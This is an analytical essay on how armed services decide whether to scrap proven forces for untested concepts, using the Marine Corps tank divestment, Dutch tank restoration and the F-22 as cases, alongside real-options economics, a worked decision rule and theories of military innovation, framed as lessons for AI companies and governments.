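# How institutions argue over giving up proven military forces for untested concepts, and what AI companies and governments can learn from it

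## Giving up proven forces to pay for untested ones

In March 2020 the US Marine Corps announced that it would give up all its tanks and the battalions that operated them. Marine tank crews had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan within the previous twenty years. The Corps wanted the money and people for a lighter force armed with missiles and drones, which would move among small temporary bases on islands and coasts in a war with China. No force had tested that idea in battle. *Force Design 2030* (Gonzales, 2021), an official account of the disposal, reports that the Corps had passed more than 400 of its roughly 450 tanks to the Army by November 2021. The Corps called the whole reorganisation Force Design 2030 until early 2024, when it dropped the "2030".

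Armed services repeatedly have to decide whether to scrap something that works for something that may work better, when no one can properly test the new thing beforehand and the old one would be hard to get back. They also have to decide what to do with experienced members who think the institution is making a mistake. Armed forces have argued over these decisions for a century, often in public. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the governments that deal with them now face decisions with some of the same features.

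An operating concept is a written account of how a force intends to fight a future war, which planners use to decide what units and equipment it needs. Expeditionary Advanced Base Operations is one of the two concepts behind Force Design. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Marine Corps Force Design Initiative* (2025) describes mobile units, hard to detect and fairly easy to supply, that work from austere sites near a contested sea and help the fleet deny that sea to an enemy. A planner who accepts this concept has an obvious use for anti-ship missiles but not for heavy tanks.

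A proven capability is a type of unit or weapon that has shown its worth in combat, such as tanks or cannon artillery. The proof always comes from a particular kind of war. In 2021 the Air Force testified that its MQ-9 Reaper drone was extremely valuable where enemies had almost no air defences, but asked to fly fewer Reaper patrols because it was preparing for enemies with many air defences (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2022*, 2021).

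"Divest to invest" means scrapping existing forces so that the money and people saved can go to new ones. General David Berger, the commandant who began Force Design, wrote that "we must first divest of legacy programs," which puts the cuts before the replacements. The services usually call whatever they mean to drop "legacy," a term that assumes it should be dropped. In *Want To Shed Older Weapons?* (Spoehr 2021), Thomas Spoehr, a retired Army general, recalls that when he asked a Washington insider to define the term, the reply was "something made in someone else's state or district."

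### Why a divestment is hard to undo

The Marine Corps can get rid of its tanks quickly, and the crews then disperse. *A farewell to armor*, in Stars and Stripes, reported that hundreds of Marines in tank units could learn another job or move to the Army and remain tankers, and that those with fifteen years' service could apply to retire early. The Corps also abolished every job specialty tied to its tank battalions, according to *Marines to Shut Down All Tank Units, Cut Infantry Battalions* (2020), so no recruit can now begin a Marine career in tanks. In fifteen or twenty years the Corps will have few instructors who ever commanded a tank, and few generals with a reason to argue for bringing tanks back.

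The Dutch army's tanks show what it takes to restore a force after giving it up. The army had almost 1,000 tanks at the height of the Cold War and disbanded its last two tank battalions in 2011. TWZ's *Dutch Decide To Bring Back Main Battle Tanks* attributes the decision to budget cuts and a belief that such forces were no longer needed. The aim was to save money, so this was not strictly divest to invest, but the problem of rebuilding is the same. In 2014 the government sold its last 100 tanks to Finland. Ten years later the state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, proposed buying 46 new ones. His letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Materieelprojecten* (2024), put the cost at between €1 billion and €2.5 billion. The battalion would need about 500 soldiers, most of whom the army would have to recruit and train. Several countries were competing for places on a production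 line that the manufacturer had only just reopened. Dutch ranges were too small for a tank battalion to train on, so the ministry hoped to base it in Germany.

Tuinman expected to finish by 2030, but Defense News' *Netherlands buys 46 Leopard tanks from KNDS* (2025) reported that the last tank would arrive in 2031 under the May 2025 contract. The Dutch had kept some ability to operate tanks, because since 2015 their soldiers had crewed one company of a German tank battalion in tanks leased from Germany.

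Reversing the Dutch decision will have taken about seven years from the letter to the last delivery, at a price the country can bear. Other decisions are so expensive to reverse that no one does it. The United States stopped making the F-22 fighter after 187 aircraft, although the Air Force had originally wanted 381, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*. Congress later ordered a study of what reopening the production line would take. Rogoway and Trevithick (2018) obtained the Air Force's estimate and published it in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*. The estimate was $9.9 billion in start-up costs spread over five years, and $50.3 billion altogether for 194 more aircraft, or about $259 million each.

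About 95 percent of the machine tools survived, so they were not the obstacle. RAND's *Retaining F-22A Tooling* had estimated that storing all of them, rather than only those needed for repairs, would cost an extra $17 million plus a small annual sum. That is a very low price for option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. But the factory space had gone or was being used for the newer F-35, and the radar and engine were out of production. Redesigning four subsystems accounted for $5.8 billion of the start-up cost. Rogoway and Trevithick thought the estimate peculiarly high and suspected that the Air Force, which worried that the F-22 would compete with the F-35 for money, had reached its conclusion in advance. They may be right, but even half the start-up estimate would be nearly $5 billion, spent before the first aircraft flew.

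Given enough time and money, a country can replace almost any equipment, but it cannot reverse the outcome of a war fought after the old force has gone and before anyone has rebuilt it. Whether a decision is slow or impossible to reverse therefore depends partly on when the next war starts, which no one knows. The Navy used a small version of this argument in 2021 against keeping an ageing cruiser, saying that repairs would return the ship to service only after the worst of the cruiser shortage had passed. A hard-to-reverse commitment is a decision that would take years to undo, or cost far more to undo than it saved. The Dutch decision to give up tanks and the American decision to end F-22 production are both examples.

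### Who decides and who can object in the United States

The trade usually starts with the service chief, who is the commandant in the Marines, the chief of staff in the Army and Air Force, and the chief of naval operations in the Navy. Chiefs sponsor the new concept and propose which units to keep, but they cannot set their own budgets. The Pentagon's yearly budget process gives each service a ceiling, so a chief who wants new missiles generally has to fund them by cutting existing forces. Much of the appeal of "divest to invest" comes from that ceiling.

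The secretary of a military department, or the secretary of defense above them, can overrule a service chief. These civilians decide what goes into the president's budget request to Congress. The administration can also remove officers who resist. General Michael Moseley, the Air Force chief, fought Secretary Robert Gates over the F-22 and lost his job in 2008. Rogoway and Trevithick connect the two events, though Gates cited the Air Force's careless handling of nuclear weapons. *Lawmakers warn Hegseth against political firings of generals* (Shane, 2025) reports that in February 2025 lawmakers from both parties asked Secretary Pete Hegseth to explain his reasons before dismissing any senior officer. President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that evening.

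Congress has the strongest check, because it passes the budget and can write a prohibition into law. In 2021 the law forbade the Air Force to retire any A-10 ground-attack aircraft. The Air Force also had to keep its Global Hawk surveillance drones until it could show that a replacement would be more capable and cheaper to run, but the secretary of defense could waive that rule and did. The law also requires the Marine Corps to have at least three combat divisions and three air wings, with forces "of combined arms". Combined arms means using infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. But the statute does not require tanks, so the Corps could drop them without a change in the law.

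Members of Congress defend jobs at home, so a service can rarely close a production line quietly. Spoehr concedes that their resistance is sometimes needed to stop a badly justified plan. They are better placed to block a retirement than to design a force, and the Pentagon also bargains with them. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that if Congress withheld $350 billion in extra funding, the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on drones, according to Smith (2026) in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. By August, three of the four committees that handle the defence budget had reworked the administration's request, according to McDougall (2026) in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*. Members of Congress also depend on others for facts. Wakeman (2026) reported in *White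 House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* that under an order of November 2026, contractors must report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk their contracts.

Serving officers can argue inside the chain of command until their superiors decide, and they can answer a committee's questions. General Stephen Lyons did this when the Air Force planned to retire 29 refuelling tankers while the replacement aircraft still had serious defects. His command relied on the tankers, and he told Congress that they were among its most stressed assets. Once the decision is final, officers must carry it out and cannot campaign against it in public. Some government bodies also have a dissent channel, an official procedure that lets staff put disagreement before senior decision-makers with protection from reprisal.

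Retired officers have knowledge and famous names but no authority. They have been able to voice dissent that serving officers cannot, and every living former commandant joined the campaign against Force Design. In January 2026 Hegseth called that freedom into question by censuring Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, for criticising military policy and beginning proceedings that could cut his rank and pension. A federal judge blocked the measures in February. In the opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Preliminarily Blocks Military Disciplinary Measures Against Senator* (2026), the judge reasoned that serving members have weaker speech protection but that no court had ever extended that rule to retirees. The administration appealed, and the appeal judges seemed to favour Kelly at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon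 in Free-Speech Fight*. The case was not about giving up tanks or aircraft, but its outcome could affect whether retired generals who depend on their pensions speak against such decisions.

### The two errors, and the case on each side

Critics of a divestment fear that the service will scrap forces it turns out to need, while supporters fear that it will keep forces that will fail. The supporters' favourite cautionary example is Major General John Herr, the US cavalry chief who said in 1938 that he would not give up one more horse for a tank. Supporters also think the bureaucracy is inclined to repeat his mistake. The American Enterprise Institute's *Durable Defense* (2026) describes Pentagon incentives that favour continuity over experimentation.

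The best general argument for divest to invest is that old equipment is expensive to keep and becomes more so. Lieutenant General David Nahom, who ran the Air Force's plans, told senators in 2021 that the average aircraft was 29 years old. Over twenty years the fleet had shrunk by 15 percent while the cost of sustaining it had risen by 130 percent, and older aircraft broke a third more often than they had two decades before. They also tied up mechanics. A new recruit needs at least a year of training, and experienced mechanics take years to develop and, in Nahom's words, "cannot be purchased". Each mechanic who stays with an A-10 is unavailable to an F-35 squadron. The time needed to train mechanics also makes a disbanded force hard to rebuild. Nahom concluded that it was better to accept risk now, while the country could manage it, than later.

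The old weapon may also be useless in the war that matters. Benjamin Fernandes, an Army colonel, and Benjamin Jensen apply this argument to tanks in *Divesting the Past to Secure Tomorrow's Battlefield*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. A C-17 transport aircraft can carry only one Abrams tank, so most would have to go by sea. That takes thirty days or more even if no one attacks the ships, and by then an enemy might already hold the ground it wanted.

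The strongest objection to this is that governments retire the equipment but keep the missions. Divestment then immediately widens a service's commitment-resource gap, the difference between the missions it is given and the money and people it has for them. *Bad Idea*, another CSIS commentary, cites the Navy, which had kept around 100 ships deployed for three decades while its fleet shrank, and the Air Force, which planned to buy 304 fighters over five years and retire 421. The remaining ships and aircraft wear out faster, and repairs use up some of the savings. The commentary recommends upgrading old platforms instead, at least until someone is willing to cut missions.

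Replacements also tend to arrive late or not at all. Spoehr accepts that divestment is necessary but objects to giving up equipment before its replacement is ready. When the Army replaced its M60 tanks in Germany in the 1980s, battalions handed in the old tanks and promptly received new ones, not a promise that an Abrams was "in the mail". In December 2021, Berger himself warned that the Corps could be "left in a lurch" if support dried up after the Marines had already shed their old equipment. The savings don't always go toward new equipment, either. Senator Richard Shelby pointed out that the Navy's 2022 request would save $930 million by retiring ships but cut shipbuilding by $700 million.

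These arguments conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. Nahom's figures are a good reason to retire an ageing aircraft whose successor is already being delivered. They are a weak reason to give up a working force for one that exists mainly as a concept, a decision that rests on a forecast of the next war. Gates, who made several such decisions, said that in predicting where and how America would fight next, "we have never gotten it right".

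### Why the evidence stays in dispute

The substitutes for a real test all leave room for argument. The result of a wargame, a simulated conflict in which players make decisions for opposing sides, depends partly on what the designers assumed about the weapons. Other countries' wars are real, but observers draw different lessons from them. Tuinman told the Dutch parliament that the war in Ukraine had shown tanks to be as important as ever, while Fernandes and Jensen cite the same war as a demonstration that robotic weapons work.

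Fernandes and Jensen want large simulations before the Army commits itself. They add that the simulations will be accurate only if the Army first builds experimental units, because no one has logistics and maintenance data for formations that do not exist. Under a fixed ceiling, the money and soldiers for even a few such units come from the existing force, so some divestment has to come before the evidence that would justify it. If the secretary cannot wait for the analysis, they would have him divest anyway, or at least stop paying for major upgrades to the tanks and attack helicopters.

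The only conclusive test of a concept is the war it was written for, and that war has not happened. Even if it did, it would test only the force the country had kept, so neither victory nor defeat would show whether the scrapped battalions would have made a difference.

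## When to commit and when to wait: theories of hard-to-reverse choices

Even without a war to test a new concept, a military service can usually learn something about it by waiting a year or two before scrapping the old force. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out when such a delay is worthwhile. They wrote mostly about forests and factories. Their calculations apply to armed forces more easily than their assumptions do.

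### What waiting is worth

The idea began with conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that in some important cases uncertainty about environmental damage lowers the net benefit of the activity that causes it. A government that clears a forest for farmland now cannot have the forest back next year, but if it waits, it can still clear the forest next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected values of the farmland and the forest without accounting for this asymmetry, so it is biased toward clearing. Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result the same year under the name "the irreversibility effect".

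Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later built a general theory of business investment on the same idea in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck had already given a simple example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $300, and the usual business-school advice is to build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it gives up a year of sales but avoids owning a factory that makes $50 widgets. Its expected profit in today's money is then $386, and the extra $86 is the option value.

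Even in this example, the firm should build at once rather than wait if the factory cost less than $642, because a lost year of sales would then matter more than the risk of a low price. It should also build at once if it had to choose between now and never.

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait to invest until a project's benefits are twice its cost. They applied the same analysis to the decision to scrap a project, which is closer to the military's decision about whether to give up a proven force.

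Option value can justify keeping an old force for now, but not forever. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about a forest that could be cleared for farmland. Leaving the forest alone for now is better than promising never to clear it, as long as there is some chance that farmland will turn out to be worth more. Similarly, an army that keeps its tanks for two more years can still scrap them afterwards, but a law requiring tanks permanently would take away that option.

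Economists have argued over where the value of waiting comes from. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concluded that the measures used in conservation and in business were the same, and that delay has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that the two measures differ, because being able to do a project later can be worth something even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. By his rule, a decision-maker should act now only if the project's value today exceeds the value of learning plus the value of being able to act later. A military service might gain from delaying the scrapping of its tanks, even without running any trial, if the factory making its new missiles could not deliver them for three years, because scrapping the tanks today would leave it with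 neither until then.

### A rule for committing or waiting

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, gave the condition in a compact form. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. The following illustration applies that condition to a service that can either scrap a proven force now or wait for the result of a trial. All the numbers are invented. Four quantities matter:

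- p is the chance that the new concept works.
- D is the loss from adopting it late if it works, which includes the risk that a war comes first.
- L is the loss from having scrapped the old force if the concept fails.
- q is the chance that a trial exposes a concept that would fail.

Assume that a working concept always passes the trial and is still worth adopting afterwards, and that the trial itself is free.

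A service that commits now loses nothing if the concept works and loses L if it fails, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. A service that waits loses D if the concept works, because it adopts the concept late. If the concept would fail, the trial exposes it with probability q, and the service keeps its old force and loses nothing. Otherwise the trial misses the flaw, and the service scraps the old force anyway and loses L. The expected loss from waiting is therefore pD + (1 − p)(1 − q)L. Committing now is better when that sum is larger than (1 − p)L, which simplifies to:

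pD > (1 − p)qL

The left side is the expected cost of delay, and the right side is the expected loss that the trial prevents.

Let p be 0.5, D be 30 and L be 40. With a perfect trial (q = 1), the comparison is 15 against 20, so the service should wait. For the same concept and stakes, a weak trial that catches only half of all failing concepts (q = 0.5) makes it 15 against 10, so the service should commit. At these values, a trial has to catch at least three in four failing concepts to justify the delay. More confidence in the concept also favors committing. With p at 0.6, even a perfect trial gives 18 against 16, so the service should commit.

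The value of more study therefore depends on the quality of the study. If a staff paper reworks assumptions that everyone already holds, its q is close to zero, and a service that waits for it incurs D and gains nothing. People who ask for more study should be able to name the flaw it might find and estimate how likely it is to find it. But sponsors can abuse the rule too, by designing a trial that the concept cannot fail. This also pushes q to zero, so the sponsor can correctly say that waiting for the trial is useless. The service should apply the rule using the q of the best trial it could afford, regardless of which trial the sponsor offers.

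A pilot with a few real units usually raises q, because crews and mechanics run into problems that planners did not imagine. It can also lower D, since a service that has already trained two units can expand faster than one that starts from nothing. Sometimes, though, a small step reveals very little. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* analyses cases in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as the example, and finds that the advantage of waiting can disappear. The US Army has a milder version of this problem, because it lacks logistics data for formations it has not yet built, but a few battalions may be enough to supply the data.

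Keeping part of the old force in reserve lowers L. In the illustration, if a reserve cut L from 40 to below 30, the service should commit now even though a perfect trial was available. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes the general policy as paying a premium to keep flexibility while new information comes in. The premium is useful only if it preserves what the service would need to restore the old force, and for the F-22 stored tools were not enough. Parked tanks barely lower L if the crews and instructors have gone. The Dutch soldiers who crewed German tanks were probably a more valuable reserve for their army than a warehouse of Dutch tanks would have been.

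### Where the rule runs into trouble

The rule requires a value for p, which is what the two sides are arguing about. With a perfect trial and the other numbers unchanged, the break-even value is about 0.57. An officer who puts the chance at 0.5 and a colleague who puts it at 0.6 hardly disagree about the concept, yet under the rule the first should wait and the second should commit. Neither has records of enough similar cases to tell which figure is more accurate. D and L are no easier to estimate, since each includes the chance of losing a war.

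The standard models also leave out an opponent who reacts to the decision. In these models, building a factory does not change the price of widgets, but an enemy who sees a service reorganise around small missile units will look for ways to find them. A concept that would have worked when the service adopted it may not work ten years later, and committing early gives the enemy longer to prepare. But rivals can also be a reason to commit early. Pindyck accepts that firms sometimes have to invest quickly to pre-empt a competitor, and that irreversibility matters less to a decision when there is less time to wait.

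The harm from adopting an innovation late varies a good deal. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, reviews a book by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich on military innovations that upset the existing order. Rivals usually copy them before long. Germany's combination of tanks and aircraft succeeded in the early campaigns of the Second World War, but by the end the Allies fought the same way with far more of both. The United States and Britain had time to catch up, partly because the sea separated them from the German army. France did not have time, and fell in six weeks. More recently, about 10 percent of the missiles and bombs the United States used against Iraq in 1991 were precision-guided, and about 60 percent in 2003. Overy judges that the American lead over China and Russia is now slender at best. A service that expects a lasting advantage from moving first has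 probably set D too high, unless it is as exposed as France was.

Waiting can be the irreversible choice. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, distinguishes the sunk cost of an environmental policy, which is a reason to wait, from permanent damage to the environment, which is a reason to act early. Counting only one of them leads to waiting too long or acting too soon. Armed services have the same problem, because disbanding a force is hard to reverse and so is losing a war by keeping it too long.

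The original result is also firmest for all-or-nothing choices, but a service can often choose how much to cut, for example by giving up a third of its cannon artillery. Economists disagree about whether the prospect of learning more should always make the first cut smaller. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it does so more widely than economists had recognised, though not for decision-makers who strongly dislike uneven results from one period to the next. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product that might turn out to be harmful, and found that expected scientific progress justifies using less of it now only if people's attitudes to risk meet fairly restrictive conditions. Expecting to know more in five years may therefore not be enough to justify a smaller cut now.

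Finally, some critics ask for delay because they expect it to kill the plan. The sponsoring general will retire, and Congress may spend the money on something else. In the illustration, let W, the loss from never adopting a concept that works, be 60. If "wait" really means "never", the expected loss from waiting is pW, or 30 when p is 0.5, compared with 20 for committing now. The service should then commit, just as Pindyck's firm should build when it has to choose between now and never. If the critics do mean to run a perfect trial and accept the result, the loss from waiting is 15, and waiting is the best choice. The value of delay therefore depends partly on whether the people asking for it are sincere. Both sides can make their good faith easier to check by agreeing, before the trial starts, on a decision date and on the result that would settle the matter.

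A badly run trial can do the same damage even when everyone acts in good faith. The rule assumed that a working concept always passes. Suppose instead that the trial catches every failing concept but also fails one working concept in three, which the service then drops for good. With W at 60 and p at 0.5, the expected loss from waiting rises to 20, the same as for committing now. An error rate of one in three is plausible, because new units perform poorly in their first exercises for many reasons unrelated to the concept.

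### Deciding when no one agrees on the odds

If the two sides cannot agree on p, they can look for a plan that works reasonably well across the whole range of values that reasonable people defend. Robust decision making, a method developed largely at RAND, a research organisation that works mainly for the US military, uses computer models to do this. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with ordinary analysis, which uses models and data to describe a single best-estimate future and then looks for the best plan for it. In robust decision making, analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for what the futures in which it fails have in common, change the plan to deal with those conditions, and run it again. The result is often an adaptive plan, which sets out in advance what the organisation will watch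 for and how it will respond.

The illustration above allows a very small version of this. The table gives the expected loss from four plans when p is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with D at 30 and L at 40 as before. In the fourth plan, which is new, the service commits now but spends 6 on a reserve that cuts L to 15.

| Plan | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Wait for a perfect trial | 12 | 18 | 24 |
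| Wait for a weak trial (q = 0.5) | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Commit now, keep a reserve | 15 | 12 | 9 |

Committing with a reserve is the best plan only in the middle column, but it is never far from the best. A sceptic who puts p at 0.4 and an enthusiast who puts it at 0.8 could both accept it without settling their argument. In the table, waiting for a weak trial is never better than committing at once, so they could also agree to drop that plan. The reserve looks good only because of the numbers chosen for it. If the 6 spent on it reduced L only to 30, committing with the reserve would lose 18 at p = 0.6, which is worse than committing without one. The argument would then move from whether the concept works to what a reserve costs and how much it saves. That is a better argument because people can investigate the reserve's cost and savings.

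Decision-makers can also drop probabilities and judge each plan by its worst outcome. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* does this and reaches results broadly like those of the standard theory, although the size of the effects differs considerably. In the illustration, a service that commits now could lose at most 40. A service that waits for a perfect trial could lose at most 30, so waiting is better. If the trial is imperfect, the service that waits might also lose 40, and the worst-case test ranks the two plans equally. The test also ignores how unlikely the worst case might be, which makes it a poor guide for an armed service, since almost every option it has could end in a lost war.

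Defence planners have tried robust decision making on a modest scale. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to choosing which air-delivered bombs and missiles to buy, and RAND describes the study as a proof of concept. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) then recommended the method to a new Air Force planning office for developing concepts and designing the future force, as well as for planning equipment. Evaluating concepts this way is much harder than choosing bombs. Planners know roughly what a given bomb does to a given target, so they can model many wars with different mixes of bombs, but nobody has a comparable model of how small island bases would fare against China. If the model leaves out the reason a concept would fail, running it through a thousand futures will not reveal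 it. Someone also has to choose the range of futures. In a dispute like the one over tanks, the method's main benefit may be that each side has to describe the conditions under which its own plan would fail.

### How services actually settle the argument

Generals and ministers rarely use formulas to make decisions. Political scientists who study military innovation have instead asked who has the power and motive to push a change through, and they have given three main answers.

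In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a comparison of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, Barry Posen argued that armed services left to themselves seldom innovate unless they have just lost a war. *Five Costs of Military Innovation* (Andrews and Macdonald, 2016) summarises the premise he shares with the political scientist James Q. Wilson, that organisations resist change because they exist to reduce uncertainty and change adds to it. In his account, political leaders step in when a foreign threat grows, but they lack technical knowledge and so rely on dissident officers, whom he calls mavericks. The British case fits this account best. In the late 1930s ministers pushed the Royal Air Force to put fighters for home defence ahead of the bombers that its leaders preferred.

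If Posen's theory is right, service chiefs should defend the old force while civilians press for the new one, and civilian pressure should rise with the danger. Force Design does not fit well, because the commandant began it, although he was responding to a threat that civilian leaders had also emphasised. American civilians also often defend the old force, as when Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring the A-10. Civilian pressure can also fail, as it did in the early 1960s when President Kennedy pressed the US Army to prepare for guerrilla warfare and the Army changed little. Posen's theory is most convincing where one authority controls both the service and its money, and where some officers already have a workable alternative. In the United States, the president and Congress share that control.

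Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), doubted that civilians and mavericks matter so much. He argued that even in Posen's British case, air force officers had worked on air defence for years before ministers took an interest. Rosen traced peacetime innovation to senior officers whom the service already respects. They set out a new theory of how to win, then open a path to high rank for young officers who practise the new way of war. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who had commanded a battleship, ran the US Navy's aviation bureau from 1921. A 1926 law he supported reserved the command of aircraft carriers for aviators, so a young pilot could expect a career. The change takes about as long as it takes those young officers to become admirals.

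Rosen's theory implies that promotion lists are a better guide than the concept paper to whether a divestment will last. If the officers who lead the new units are not promoted, the service will probably drift back once the sponsor retires, and a commandant normally serves only four years. The theory also helps explain why divestments are so hard to undo, because abolishing a specialty, as the Marine Corps did with tanks, closes a promotion path. But changing a service through promotions takes twenty years, which is little help to a country that expects a war in five. Promotion also does not test whether the new concept is right, since officers who owe their rank to a mistaken concept would defend it as firmly as those who owe theirs to a good one. By then, the service would also be getting its estimate of p from people with a stake in the answer.

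Owen Coté and Harvey Sapolsky emphasised competition between services. Coté's 1996 doctoral dissertation compared two of the US Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The Navy developed Polaris quickly in the 1950s, when it was competing with the Air Force for the nuclear mission and its funding. Decades later, with much less rivalry, it was slower to embrace the more accurate Trident II. Sapolsky, who had written a history of the Polaris programme, argued that civilians should encourage this kind of rivalry because competing services bring them alternatives and have every reason to expose each other's weaknesses. In 1949, for example, after the secretary of defense cancelled a new aircraft carrier, Navy officers criticised the Air Force's B-36 bomber in detail before Congress. The officers had a stake in the outcome, but they gave Congress criticism that the Air Force would not have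 volunteered.

If Coté and Sapolsky are right, a service will change fastest when another service could take over one of its missions, and slowest when each service can count on a fixed share of the budget. Overlap between services also makes mistakes less harmful. The Marine Corps could give up tanks with less risk because the Army still had thousands, although the Army would have to get them to the fight in time. Rivalry also has drawbacks. It rewards what impresses Congress, which may not be what wins wars, and in the 1950s it led the Army and the Air Force to build two very similar missiles, Jupiter and Thor. It also doesn't help when every service wants to drop the same capability, since no rival will argue for keeping it.

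Posen, Rosen, Coté and Sapolsky mainly tried to explain why services change at all, and most of the changes they studied turned out well. Kendrick Kuo's theory of harmful innovation starts instead from the worry that a service with too little money for its missions will gamble on an untested concept and pay for it by cutting forces it needs.

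## Historical comparisons from 1919 to 1965

Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, tries to explain why some changes make a military service fight worse. He set out his theory in his dissertation, *Military Magic*, and published its main case in 2022 as *Dangerous Changes*, an article in *International Security*. He was still finishing a book on the subject in October 2025, according to the Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025). The dissertation covers cases from 1919 to 1965, when several services staked their future on an untested concept and most of them then had to fight.

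### How desperation spoils a new idea

Kuo's theory begins with the gap between a military service's commitments and its resources, which can open when the service gets new missions or when it loses money and people. He expects the worst when both happen at once, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". If only one happens, the existing units still look useful for much of the work, and officers can spend years testing and debating a new idea.

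A government could close a wicked mismatch by dropping missions or by paying for a larger force. Dropping missions can look like weakness or like the betrayal of an ally, and voters may prefer to spend the money on something else. A new way of fighting that promises to do more with less lets politicians avoid both. Kuo does not try to predict whether a service will come up with one. He argues that if it does, the process tends to go wrong in four steps:

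1. Radical proposals get a hearing. Senior officers would normally reject a plan to let one new weapon replace most of an army. Officers who already expect to fail at their missions, and who worry that the government will stop needing them, are more willing to listen.
2. Officers read thin evidence hopefully. They take a good result as proof and blame a bad one on the equipment, the umpires or the commander.
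3. The service rushes. It commits itself to the new units before anyone has properly studied the obvious countermeasures.
4. It strips older forces to pay for the new ones, before it has good grounds for believing that the new ones work.

When war comes, the service finds that the new units cannot carry out its missions alone and that the enemy attacks wherever the old units used to provide cover. It then has to relearn the old methods while fighting. This relearning is the theory's most useful prediction because historians can look for it in the records.

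Scrapping units widens the gap, and in Kuo's account the gap drives a service to scrap units, so one round of cuts can lead to another.

The theory is hard to test because almost every service chief says their missions exceed their resources, so anyone can find evidence of a mismatch in the archives after a defeat. A useful test would compare cases in which missions clearly grew while resources clearly fell with cases in which that did not happen.

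### British and German tanks

The British army after the First World War is a clear example of a mismatch between an army's size and its commitments. It shrank from 3.5 million men at the armistice to 800,000 a year later and 350,000 the year after that. Meanwhile, the empire it had to police had grown from a fifth of the world's land to a quarter. Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the army, warned ministers that it would be "strong nowhere, weak everywhere". In 1919 the cabinet told the services to plan as if there would be no great war for ten years, an assumption it kept until 1932. The army's budget fell by a quarter between 1922 and 1926, although in 1925 Britain also guaranteed the borders between Germany, France and Belgium.

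J. F. C. Fuller, a colonel, and Basil Liddell Hart, a captain who became a well-known military writer, proposed fast formations made up almost entirely of tanks, which would race past the front line and wreck the enemy's headquarters and communications. The army had won its battles of 1918 with combined arms, using artillery to suppress the German guns while infantry and tanks advanced together. Fuller and Liddell Hart thought the tank made most of that unnecessary. Liddell Hart wrote that it would "swallow the infantryman, the field artilleryman, the engineer and signaller". Fuller reckoned that one of the new divisions would be worth at least four of the existing ones in a great war, and far more in a colonial one. He also suggested that tanks could disperse rioters with gas. The army could pay for the new formations by cutting the other arms.

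The army tested the idea in 1927 by forming the Experimental Mechanized Force, the first fully mechanised combat brigade in the world, and setting it against an infantry division and a horsed cavalry brigade. The mechanised force had to seize some high ground, but the infantry marched through the night and got there first. In 1928 the same infantry division, reinforced with some tanks, armoured cars and extra artillery, held the experimental force to a stalemate. Major General John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the exercises, wrote that he had planned them to bring out the force's limitations rather than show off its powers. The force's 1927 commander concluded that such formations were vulnerable to anti-tank weapons and artillery. Many of the medium tanks broke down even on short trips.

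These unusually honest trials exposed the weakness that would hurt the army most in the desert, but the tank enthusiasts explained the results away. Liddell Hart complained that the umpires gave too much credit to anti-tank guns that existed only as coloured flags, which were "cheap to provide and easy to wave". He had a point, since real guns cost money and a division might not get enough of them. The vehicles were also poor substitutes for the ones the enthusiasts wanted. A single experimental tank could cost more than the army's whole yearly budget for tank experiments. But arguments like these can excuse any result. General Sir George Milne, then head of the army, told the experimental force in September 1927 that "we are working on absolutely the right lines". The chance that a trial exposes a failing concept therefore depends on who interprets the results as well as who designs the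 exercise.

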